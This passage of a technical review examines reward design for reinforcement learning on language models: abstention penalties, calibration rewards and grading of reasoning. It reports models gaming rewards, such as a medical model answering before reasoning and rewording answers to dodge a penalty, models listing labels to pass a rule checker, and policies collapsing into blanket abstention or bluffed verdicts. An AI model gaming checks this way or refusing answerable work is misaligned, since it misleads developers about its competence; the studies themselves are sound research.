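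In GRPO, the penalty for wrong answers switches training from discouraging abstention to encouraging it. Suppose a policy attempts a question eight times, with two lucky guesses, four wrong guesses and two abstentions. Without a penalty, the average reward is 0.25, so each abstention has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.25, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.25 and becomes more likely. Each lucky guess still has the highest advantage, +1.25, but each wrong guess has −0.75, so the advantages of the six guesses sum to −0.5.

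### The argument against right-or-wrong marking

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because they are graded in ways that give no credit for abstaining. They prove that if every response earns either 1 or 0, and abstaining always earns 0, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer has a chance above zero of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

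Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale, but its instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a passable answer containing false statements. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They conclude that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

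Their remedy is to add a confidence target to the instructions of existing tests. For example, a test could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points and "I don't know" loses none. (For a target of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the target lets one model adapt to every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, no single model will be best, because harsher penalties favor more cautious models.

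Balepur and colleagues note that tests for people rarely penalize wrong answers, partly because such penalties can cause anxiety, but they see no harm in stressing a language model. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that use these penalties or have used them, including India's engineering entrance exam.

A more serious objection is that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A doctor who says that a rash is probably an allergy, but that a fever would change the diagnosis, has neither answered outright nor abstained. Kalai and colleagues accept this and call their scheme a "false trichotomy", which they consider better than a false dichotomy. The proof also concerns the best possible response, which a model may not give. Even if guessing maximises the score, changing the score may not make a model abstain on the right questions. That depends on whether the model can tell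 which answers are doubtful, and on how training with the new reward changes its behaviour.

### Three reward designs

An error penalty can vary from prompt to prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, or stay fixed throughout training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a fixed penalty of 1, so a right answer scores 1, abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. They used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, and compared several rewards for abstention.

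The table shows the results for the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it also received documents from a search. The confidence needed follows from the rewards. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
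| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The top row shows that penalizing errors achieves nothing if abstentions get the same penalty. In GRPO, rewards of 1 and −1 have the same effect as the usual 1 and 0, apart from their scale. The policy trained this way almost stopped abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Raising the reward for abstention from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by 3.7 points. If the two policies otherwise gave the same answers, only about one in six of the answers replaced by abstentions was right.

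Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the highest "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But this score is the average reward under that scheme, so the comparison favours the policy trained on it. If each abstention were worth half a point, the policy in the bottom row would lead by about two points. The best reward for abstaining depends on how much harm an error does, which can't be determined from this experiment.

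One of their tests comes close to a fixed-option question because it uses comparisons that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% afterwards, and its right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Judging by the published percentages, the test probably had only about 100 questions. These results also omit the policy that lost points for abstaining, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than from treating abstention neutrally.

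Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state a numerical confidence along with every answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), combines the usual mark for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

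$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. To see why, suppose that the answer is right with probability *p*. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward rises until *q* = *p*, where it is highest, and then falls. A penalty on the absolute difference between *q* and *y* would reward exaggeration, because whenever *p* is above 50%, the average penalty is lowest at *q* = 1.

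When the policy reports its confidence truthfully, its expected reward simplifies to *p*². This increases with *p*, so the policy still does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. For a blind guess among four options, reporting 25% confidence gives an average reward of 0.0625, while claiming certainty gives −0.5.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy), while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often make calibration worse. Their design also has a practical advantage over a fixed penalty because it doesn't commit the developer to one confidence threshold. A hospital could ignore answers below 95% confidence, while a quiz app could accept anything above 50%.

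However, RLCR doesn't stop training from reinforcing lucky guesses. A right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence, so at 25% confidence a lucky guess still earns half a point more than a wrong one. That is half the gap under the ordinary reward, but GRPO will still make the reasoning behind the lucky guess more likely. If every answer in the group states the same confidence, the original version of GRPO cancels this reduction when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

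### How a penalty can end in universal abstention

With the three-valued reward, Wei and colleagues trained a policy that abstained on some questions and answered others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found that penalising wrong answers can also produce a policy that answers almost everything or almost nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer.

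Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. The break-even penalty was therefore 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties, set at multiples of this value, and tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, it had abstained on 2% of these new problems.

| Penalty | Multiple of break-even | Accuracy needed | Runs | Abstained after training |
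|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the policy abstained even on every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. This was a poor strategy, because correct answers don't incur the penalty. At the two lowest penalties, the policy kept answering most problems on which its chance of success was below the break-even point.

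A single penalty can have this effect because GRPO adjusts one set of weights for all problems, so making "I don't know" more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. Problems that the policy sometimes gets wrong can also influence it more than those it always solves. At a penalty of 9.38, answering a problem that the policy always solves earns 1 point more than abstaining, while answering one that it solves half the time earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 9.38, or about 4.2 points less. The second problem therefore pushes the policy towards abstaining about four times as strongly as the first pushes it towards answering.

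Bottman and Oblomkov measured such spillover on a logic task, where training on one kind of problem changed the policy's verdicts on another kind about as much as on the first. Extending this finding to the maths problems is an inference, but it fits the results. Spillover also explains why the policy doesn't recover, since once all eight responses to a problem are "I don't know", every advantage is zero and nothing makes answering more likely again. At the highest penalty, answers had disappeared from the training samples by step 80.

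### The threshold and the race

Bottman and Oblomkov treat abstention as one case of a wider problem, in which a reward pays a fixed amount *b* for a response that needs no checking and *r* for an attempt that passes a check. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, it earns *pr* on average. In a GRPO group of *n* responses with *k* unchecked ones, the expected advantage of an attempt is

$$A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

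Training should therefore favour attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1. Adding λ to every reward fits abstention into this form and leaves the advantages unchanged. A right answer then earns 1 + λ, abstention earns λ and a wrong answer earns 0. The ratio becomes *p*(1 + λ)/λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

In their other tasks, the unchecked response is a bluff. In one, the policy must say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it can answer "correct" and receive *b* without a check. A policy that collapses on this task calls nearly every buggy program correct.

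Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on both sides of the threshold in seven conditions: four versions of a logic task, two code models and the maths problems. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, including the maths run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, where the ratio was 0.94. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from a single run.

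They attribute the survivors to improvement through practice. Below the threshold, each update makes attempts rarer, but practice also makes the remaining attempts more accurate. If accuracy rises above *b*/*r* before attempts disappear, training starts to make attempts more common. The maths policy at 1.25 times break-even started at 70% accuracy and needed 75%, which it passed within 40 steps. At four times break-even, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but it needed to reach 90%. The gain at 1.25 times break-even probably did not come only from abstaining on hard problems, because accuracy also rose in the runs with the lowest penalty, which hardly abstained at all.

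A control experiment on the logic task tested this explanation by replacing the check with a lottery. Each attempt earned *r* with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not it was accurate, so the average reward at the start was the same as with the check. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived and two were undecided at the end, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

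The race suggests a schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first gives a large reward for successful attempts, then cuts it to the intended level once the policy has improved enough to bring *pr*/*b* above 1 at that level. On a harder version of the logic task, they applied a reward with a starting ratio of 0.92 to the untrained model and to one that had already trained on a more generous reward. The model with earlier training still gave the honest verdict on 78% to 82% of the relevant problems at the end of three runs. The untrained model fell to between 4% and 15% early on and finished at 20% to 47%. All three successful runs started from the same improved model, so they are less independent than they appear.

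Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on abstention, which would mean starting with a small penalty and raising it later. Their maths runs suggest the penalty could rise to about 3.8, since accuracy on answered problems rose to 79% at the lowest penalty. That is well above the original break-even of 2.34, but still too low for a developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence.

The threshold doesn't explain every result. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model was right on about 39% of the CRAG questions it answered without search results. With a penalty of 1, *pr*/*b* was about 0.78, the same as in the maths runs that collapsed. Yet the trained policy answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. The larger model may have been better at recognising which facts it knew. The algorithms also differed. Wei and colleagues divided advantages by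 the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov did not, but they calculate that doing so would have lowered the threshold on one of their logic tasks.

### Rewards that change during training

Bottman and Oblomkov's review of related work briefly describes several methods from 2026 that also adjust the reward for abstention as the policy learns. KARL's developers found that a fixed three-valued reward can lock a policy into abstaining too often early on, so they separate exploration from a later stage that calibrates abstention. AWA-RL adapts the reward for abstention as training progresses.

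TIAR bases the reward for abstaining on the share of the policy's sampled answers that are right, so the reward is higher on questions the policy usually gets wrong. It adds this reward after GRPO has normalised the advantages, so that it doesn't change the group's average and standard deviation. Arora and colleagues instead keep the reward for a safe fallback response at a fixed multiple of the policy's current success rate.

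Adjusting the reward question by question does not always help. Wei and colleagues gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Averaged over four tests, the truthfulness score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels marking which questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as it improved. TIAR and the method of Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by using current success rates, although success rates on multiple-choice questions will still include lucky guesses.

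### Stating the penalty without training

It takes less work to tell a trained model about the penalty and let it decide whether to answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested this on 1,118 maths questions from MMLU-Pro after deleting the right answer from each list of ten options. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong choice lost 0.5, 1 or 2. The prompt also included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. They looked mainly at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs with the original options.

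The size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often models chose a wrong option. GPT-5-mini did so on 13.1% of these questions at the lowest penalty and 13.2% at the highest, and GPT-4.1-nano on 46.8% and 46.4%. The rate varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points for any of the six models tested this way.

This is weaker evidence that models are indifferent to penalties than it seems. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses *x*, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above *x*/(4 + *x*). The thresholds for the three penalties are therefore only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that wrongly believed the correct answer was among the nine remaining options could guess at random and expect to break even at the lowest penalty. A model that was 60% sure of a wrong option should have chosen it at every penalty. The penalty would have to be 36 points to require 90%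 confidence.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions when the prompt gave the scoring rule without warning that every option might be wrong, and on 9.1% when the prompt included the warning. For the other five models, the warning lowered the rate by 8 to 30 percentage points. Telling models to abstain when uncertain helped less, and it made GPT-4.1-mini choose wrong options more often. The models could reliably solve these questions, so uncertainty about the maths was probably not the main problem. However, a deletion test can't detect needless refusal, so the warning may also have made models more likely to abstain when they shouldn't.

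Adding a confidence target to the instructions, as Kalai and colleagues propose, may therefore not be enough to change how existing models answer. The proposal may still work indirectly, by giving developers a reason to train models that respond to such targets.

### Recognition or a new favourite

A developer who wants a policy to reject bad lists could include questions with the right answer missing and reward "none of the above" on them. The risk is that the policy learns to favour "none" without checking the options. Suppose that each question has *k* ordinary options plus "none", and that "none" is correct on a share *m* of the questions. Each ordinary option is then correct on (1 − *m*)/*k* of them if the answers are evenly spread. "None" becomes the best blind guess when

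$$m > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four ordinary options, a policy that guesses blindly does better by always choosing "none" once the right answer is missing from more than 20% of the questions. Keeping the share at 20% removes this advantage, but "none" can still be the best guess for a policy that has eliminated some of the ordinary options.

The code experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov show how a model can develop a favourite answer. In these experiments, "buggy" corresponds to "none" because it is the right verdict on some items and the wrong one on others. When they trained a model only on buggy programs, it called every correct program buggy within 30 steps, although it had judged 80% of them correctly before. Mixing in correct programs prevented this only when the reward for finding bugs was moderate. At a *pr*/*b* of 2, the two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs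 after training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised 45% and 52%. Training only on questions without a right answer would probably make a model favour "none" in a similar way, and so might training on a mixed set that rewards "none" too heavily.

A policy's answers can also change without a change in what it can recognise. In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, before reward training began. After training had made the policy give the same verdict on nearly every problem, the probe could still rank the two kinds of problem correctly at least 92% of the time. The model still represented the distinction, but the policy had stopped acting on it. Conversely, training on missing answers could make a policy act on a distinction it already represents, which would be useful even if the policy didn't learn to recognise anything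 new.

Bottman and Oblomkov also cite other studies with mixed results. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems. They restored the refusals by adding such problems to training and rewarding refusal only on those. Liu, Dhole and colleagues found that GRPO led a policy to answer "unknown" to every question on one of two deduction tasks.

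Wei and colleagues compared their policy, trained with a three-valued reward, with one that had learned from worked examples to write "I don't know" on CRAG questions beyond its knowledge. On GSM8K, which neither had trained on, the policy that learned from examples abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the policy with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Learning from examples had evidently produced a habit of abstaining that had little to do with whether the model could solve the problem. The three-valued reward did not, perhaps because a needless abstention earned less than a right answer in the same group.

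A developer could test for recognition directly by setting aside pairs of questions that are identical except that one list lacks the right answer. If training raises the use of "none" from 20% to 60% on the incomplete lists and from 5% to 10% on the complete ones, the policy has mostly learned to tell them apart. If the rate rises by 40 points on both, the policy has learned to favour "none" whether or not the right answer is listed. The test should include lists that differ from the training lists in their number of options and their wording of "none", since the policy may only have learned to pick a familiar phrase. It should also keep "I don't know" as a separate response worth 0, while "none of the above" earns 1 if correct and loses λ if wrong, like any other answer.

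## The case for grading the reasoning as well as the choice

A reward of 1 or 0 gives a developer at most one bit of information about a response, however long its reasoning. A policy that guessed the right drug gets the same reward as one that worked it out. Guo and colleagues found that better distractors make lucky guesses rarer, but a developer still can't distinguish the remaining ones from reasoned answers by the reward alone. The fourth remedy therefore bases part of the reward on how the policy reached its choice.

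### How a medical model stopped reasoning

The *Med-RLVR* run of early 2025 trained a model without grading its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and gave it no examples of medical reasoning. Each response had to contain a thinking section and then an answer section, but the reward did not depend on the content of the thinking section.

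Zhang and colleagues divide the training into six stages. The model first ignored the layout, then followed it while discussing every option at length, and then became more concise. In the fourth stage, it began answering first and cutting its reasoning short. Asked about a man with itchy, watery eyes, for example, it would typically name ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment and stop there. In the fifth stage, it reasoned step by step again, but put the reasoning before the thinking section and only the answer inside it. In the last stage, it moved the reasoning back into the thinking section, although some responses still gave the answer away early.

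The policy gets the same reward whether it states the answer first or last, because the reward depends only on the option letter and the format, and the policy can produce both without reasoning. The model got around a penalty for early answers by wording them differently. Zhang and colleagues saw similar patterns in a model with 7 billion parameters. They also tried deducting points for wrong choices, which slightly lowered accuracy and made early answers more common.

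### Penalties for two bad habits

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added two penalties aimed at the habits of the fourth and fifth stages. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is 1 for a right choice in the proper layout, 0 for a wrong choice in the proper layout, and −1 for a wrong choice in a bad layout.

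*P*_answer penalizes early answers. A small language model converts the thinking section into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the thinking section is similar enough to any of these phrases, the penalty equals the similarity. *P*_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the thinking section.

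Neither penalty depends on whether the medical reasoning is correct. If a policy guesses the right option and its one-line thinking section has a similarity of 0.8, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6, while a careful argument that ends at the wrong option earns 0. Similarity is computed over the whole section, so a policy could probably also lower the penalty by adding a few sentences of irrelevant medical content.

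Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 medical questions. They tested the models on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from the health part of MMLU-Pro. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties. A violation is a response that triggers either detector.

| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
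|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same source | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro health | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, same source | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro health | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly changed Qwen2.5's behaviour. The results for Llama 3.2 are mixed, and before any training it broke the rules on only 3% of questions from the same source. The bigger weakness is that the same detectors supply both the penalties and the violation rates, so a policy that had learned to reword its early answers to evade detection would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

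Tarek and Beheshti also report that fifteen people who compared responses from the penalised Llama and the untrained one chose the penalised model's more than five times as often. This comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other training. The figures are also inconsistent, because a fivefold preference among 150 judgements would give a chi-square statistic of at least 27, but the published value is 13.36.

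### Scoring each step

A process reward model grades the content of the reasoning. Given the question and the steps so far, it estimates the probability that the next step is correct. Its training data can come from people who mark steps by hand, as in the 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that paper showed that step-level marks can improve mathematical reasoning. The labels usually record only the first wrong step, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), because it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps.

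*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a model continues the reasoning several times from a given step. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can reach the right answer from an incorrect step. Fixed options make this worse, because if a step is nonsense and the model then guesses among four options, a quarter of the continuations will still reach the right answer.

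Process reward models are learned, so a policy can exploit them too, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. How a developer combines the step scores makes a large difference. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their average is 0.67, and a policy can raise it to 0.83 by adding seven easy steps that score 0.9 each, without correcting the bad one. If the developer uses the lowest score instead of the average, the result stays at 0.2 however many steps the policy adds.

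In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical multiple-choice questions without an answer key. A medical process reward model scored each reasoning step, and the reward was the lowest of these scores, or 0 if the response had no readable answer. On one exam collection, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model's. When they rewarded the average score instead, the reward climbed almost to its maximum of 1, while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's.

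Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four tests rose from 63.5% to 74.0% with the lowest-step reward. A rival method, which rewards agreement with the model's own most frequent answer, reached 67.1%. Both methods trained the model on the test questions, without the answers. When Fan and colleagues tested the trained model on three question sets it had not trained on, its gains over the untrained model ranged from 1.1 to 9.4 points.

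So grades for reasoning can carry a lot of information about which choice is right. But much of the benefit may come from guessing the answer key more accurately. On the same exam collection, rewarding the most frequent answer gave 67.2%, rewarding the answer that the process reward model favoured gave 70.9%, and rewarding the step scores gave 72.4%. A developer with a reliable answer key already has better labels than these methods can guess, and the experiment doesn't show how much the step scores would add. The method also needs a reasonably capable policy. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on the step scores did worse on average than having the grader pick the best of 16 responses from an untrained model.

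### Combining the two signals

Most developers who have an answer key keep using it and add the reasoning grade to it. *CX-Mind* (2025) describes a model for reading chest X-rays, trained with a reward that checks the chosen option first and adds a bonus for consistent reasoning only if the option is right. One reason for this caution, given in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that step scores taken at face value may reward fluent but incorrect reasoning.

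Whether training discourages lucky guesses, meaning correct labels with poor reasoning, depends on the size of the bonus for good reasoning. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims and gives a correct label a reward of about 1.13 with good reasoning and 0.28 with poor reasoning. In a hypothetical GRPO group of eight, two responses are right with good reasoning, three are right with poor reasoning, and three are wrong and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.39, so each lucky guess has an advantage of −0.11 and becomes less likely. If every correct label earned 1 and every wrong one 0, each lucky guess would have an advantage of +0.375 and become more likely.

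This works only because the group contains a better response. If three responses are right with poor reasoning and the other five are wrong, each lucky guess has an advantage of +0.175, so training reinforces it. In the original version of GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation gives each lucky guess the same advantage it would have if the reasoning weren't graded. A bonus for good reasoning may therefore change nothing on questions that the policy can't solve, where lucky guesses matter most. To prevent this, a developer has to give a right choice with poor reasoning no more reward than a wrong choice.

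### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

A program can sometimes check whether an answer rests on the right idea without reading any reasoning. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The usual check applies the rule to the trains in the question and compares the results with their labels.

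Some models listed each train's label instead of writing a rule, answering that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on. This passes the check because it copies the labels from the question. Others disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or one of several other named cars.

To expose this shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. On 368 of 1,000 tasks, the answer from GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, passed with the original names and failed with the new ones. On the hardest 250 tasks, it found a real rule 3% of the time and used the shortcut 74% of the time. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 tasks, and the compared models trained without RLVR never did.

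Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, though they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. Their later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* adds many reasoning models that never used the shortcut, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, so RLVR evidently doesn't always produce it. The leaderboard also gives mixed support to their finding that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini's shortcut count rose from 0 to 32 to 83 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 4 to 57 and then fell to 11.

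Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice for about 500 steps, once with each check as the reward. With the ordinary check as the reward, the scores from the two checks stayed close until about step 250, then diverged to about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10 by the end. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

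A policy could still pass the renaming check by listing each eastbound train's exact combination of colours and lengths, joined with "or". This answer takes more work to write but still explains nothing. Testing the rule on new trains would catch it.

Renaming takes almost no effort and needs no judge, but it only works on answers that a program can run, which rules out an option letter or a paragraph of medical reasoning. The nearest equivalent for an exam question is to change a fact that matters and see whether the choice changes with it. For example, if the patient with the urinary infection is no longer pregnant, pregnancy is no longer a reason to avoid ciprofloxacin, and reasoning that still relies on it is wrong.

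### What a grader of reasoning can't tell

A policy may settle on an option first and write the argument afterwards. In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) took several responses to each mathematics question that all reached the same answer, and tried different ways of picking one with valid reasoning. One method used a faithfulness score from earlier research, which is calculated by interrupting the model after each step and having it answer immediately. The score is high if the model becomes confident only late, which suggests that the written steps contributed to the answer.

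Picking by this score did worse than picking at random in all six comparisons. With the smaller of two models on AQuA, a set of five-option questions, the chosen reasoning was valid 37.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for a random choice. An early answer may only mean that the model interpreted the question correctly. Encouraging reasoning that produces the choice is therefore a different goal from encouraging valid reasoning, and a penalty for early answers like Tarek and Beheshti's serves the first goal but could make the reasoning less valid. A step grader rewards valid reasoning, even when the policy wrote it after its choice was already fixed.

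Grading the steps also doesn't stop a policy from using the options to find the answer. In the question about the pregnant woman, a policy can reject doxycycline and ciprofloxacin because doctors usually avoid them in pregnancy, ceftriaxone because it needs an injection, and ampicillin because the usual bacteria often resist it. Each step is medically sound, and only nitrofurantoin remains. A grader should give this reasoning full marks, even though the policy may have been unable to name the drug without the list.

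Graders that compare the reasoning with a model answer can undervalue sound reasoning that differs from it. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) rewards similarity between the policy's steps and a reference text, which would count against a correct diagnosis reached in another way. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) also gives credit to steps that depart from the reference but support the right conclusion. This makes the grading of unusual arguments fairer, but it could also reward an invented symptom that supports the right conclusion.

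Grading the reasoning also takes a lot of compute. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 cases with a larger model as grader. The grader used four of their eight processors for the whole run of about 40 hours. Graders also disagree with each other. When Tarek and Beheshti had two language models rate the reasoning in 50 responses, the correlation between the ratings was 0.06 or below. This may be partly because the responses differed little in quality, but training on one judge's ratings would have produced a rather different policy from training on the other's.

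A developer may be able to improve a model's reasoning without grading it. Schumann and Riezler trained a small Llama model with a reward for the choice alone and used a language model to judge the reasoning behind its correct answers. On AQuA, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from 47.0% to 63.7%, but on a harder set of mathematics questions it barely changed, from 45.7% to 46.3%. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* also reports that such rewards often reinforced superficial rules of thumb on a scheduling problem and a sequence problem.

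They then tried a method that needs no grader. They used the policy's attempts at a question to calculate the probability that its true success rate is above chance, and multiplied the advantages by that probability. With eight attempts at a four-option question, the probability is about 30% if one attempt is right, 60% if two are and 99% if five are. The advantage of a single lucky correct answer therefore falls from 0.875 to about 0.26. Valid reasoning rose to 65.0% on AQuA and 50.0% on the harder set. But the method can't detect when a policy answers by elimination, because ruling out options also raises its success rate above chance.

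### Telling information from style

Schumann and Riezler compared responses that had all reached the same answer, so any method that picked valid ones more often than chance must have used something in the reasoning. On AQuA, a small scoring model trained only to predict whether answers were right picked valid reasoning 67.3% of the time. Random picking did so 47.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 79.5%. Always picking the longest response yielded valid reasoning only 26.0% of the time.

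That last figure is a reason to be careful about rewarding length. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising very short reasoning, because their model wrote much less than models usually do on mathematics and code and never checked its own work. *Aryabhata 2* uses a reward that rises with the length of the written solution, with good reason, since students need an explanation and the model often gave only the answer. But this reward trains presentation, and a developer shouldn't expect it to make the argument sound.

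Before using a grader, a developer can test whether it responds to reasoning or to style. They can collect responses with the right letter, have an expert mark which ones reason correctly, and see whether the grader separates the two groups among responses of similar length. They can then change one fact in a sound response, such as making it claim that nitrofurantoin works against pneumonia, and keep the other wording the same. If the score doesn't fall, the grader is responding to style. The test needs repeating during training, because training will push the policy toward whatever flaws the grader misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes using expert marks on a sample of responses to correct the training as well as to monitor it.

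## Whether guessed and memorised answers spoil the training

Moonshot AI excluded every multiple-choice question from its reasoning data because a model can guess the answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on multiple-choice questions, and it still improved. Supporters of the rival remedies disagree about how much a lucky guess harms training. Part of the disagreement can be settled with arithmetic, because GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group.

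### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a policy answers a question eight times, twice with sound reasoning and six times with flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning always leads to the keyed option, and flawed reasoning leads there with probability *f*. The group's expected average reward is (2 + 6*f*)/8, so the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = 1-\frac{2+6f}{8} = 0.75(1-f), \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = f-\frac{2+6f}{8} = -0.25(1-f)$$

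| How often flawed reasoning earns the reward | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, flawed | Groups in which all eight earn the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0% |
| 25% (blind guess among four options) | +0.56 | −0.19 | 0.02% |
| 50% (guess between the last two options) | +0.375 | −0.125 | 1.6% |
| 90% (weak distractors) | +0.075 | −0.025 | 53% |

Within a single group, GRPO reinforces lucky guesses. If two of the six flawed answers happen to be right, the average reward is 0.5, and each lucky guess has the same advantage as a sound answer, +0.5. But the four unlucky guesses each have an advantage of −0.5, and over many groups flawed reasoning is penalised more than it is reinforced. Blind guessing therefore weakens the signal by a quarter without reversing it. Weak distractors remove nine-tenths of the signal, and in more than half of the groups every answer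 is rewarded, so the policy learns nothing from those groups.

The example assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the keyed option, that all flawed answers have the same chance of a reward, and that this chance stays fixed during training. It also omits the division by the standard deviation in the original GRPO. In practice, some kinds of flawed reasoning earn the reward more often than others, and a policy can learn to use them.

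### Errors that strike at random

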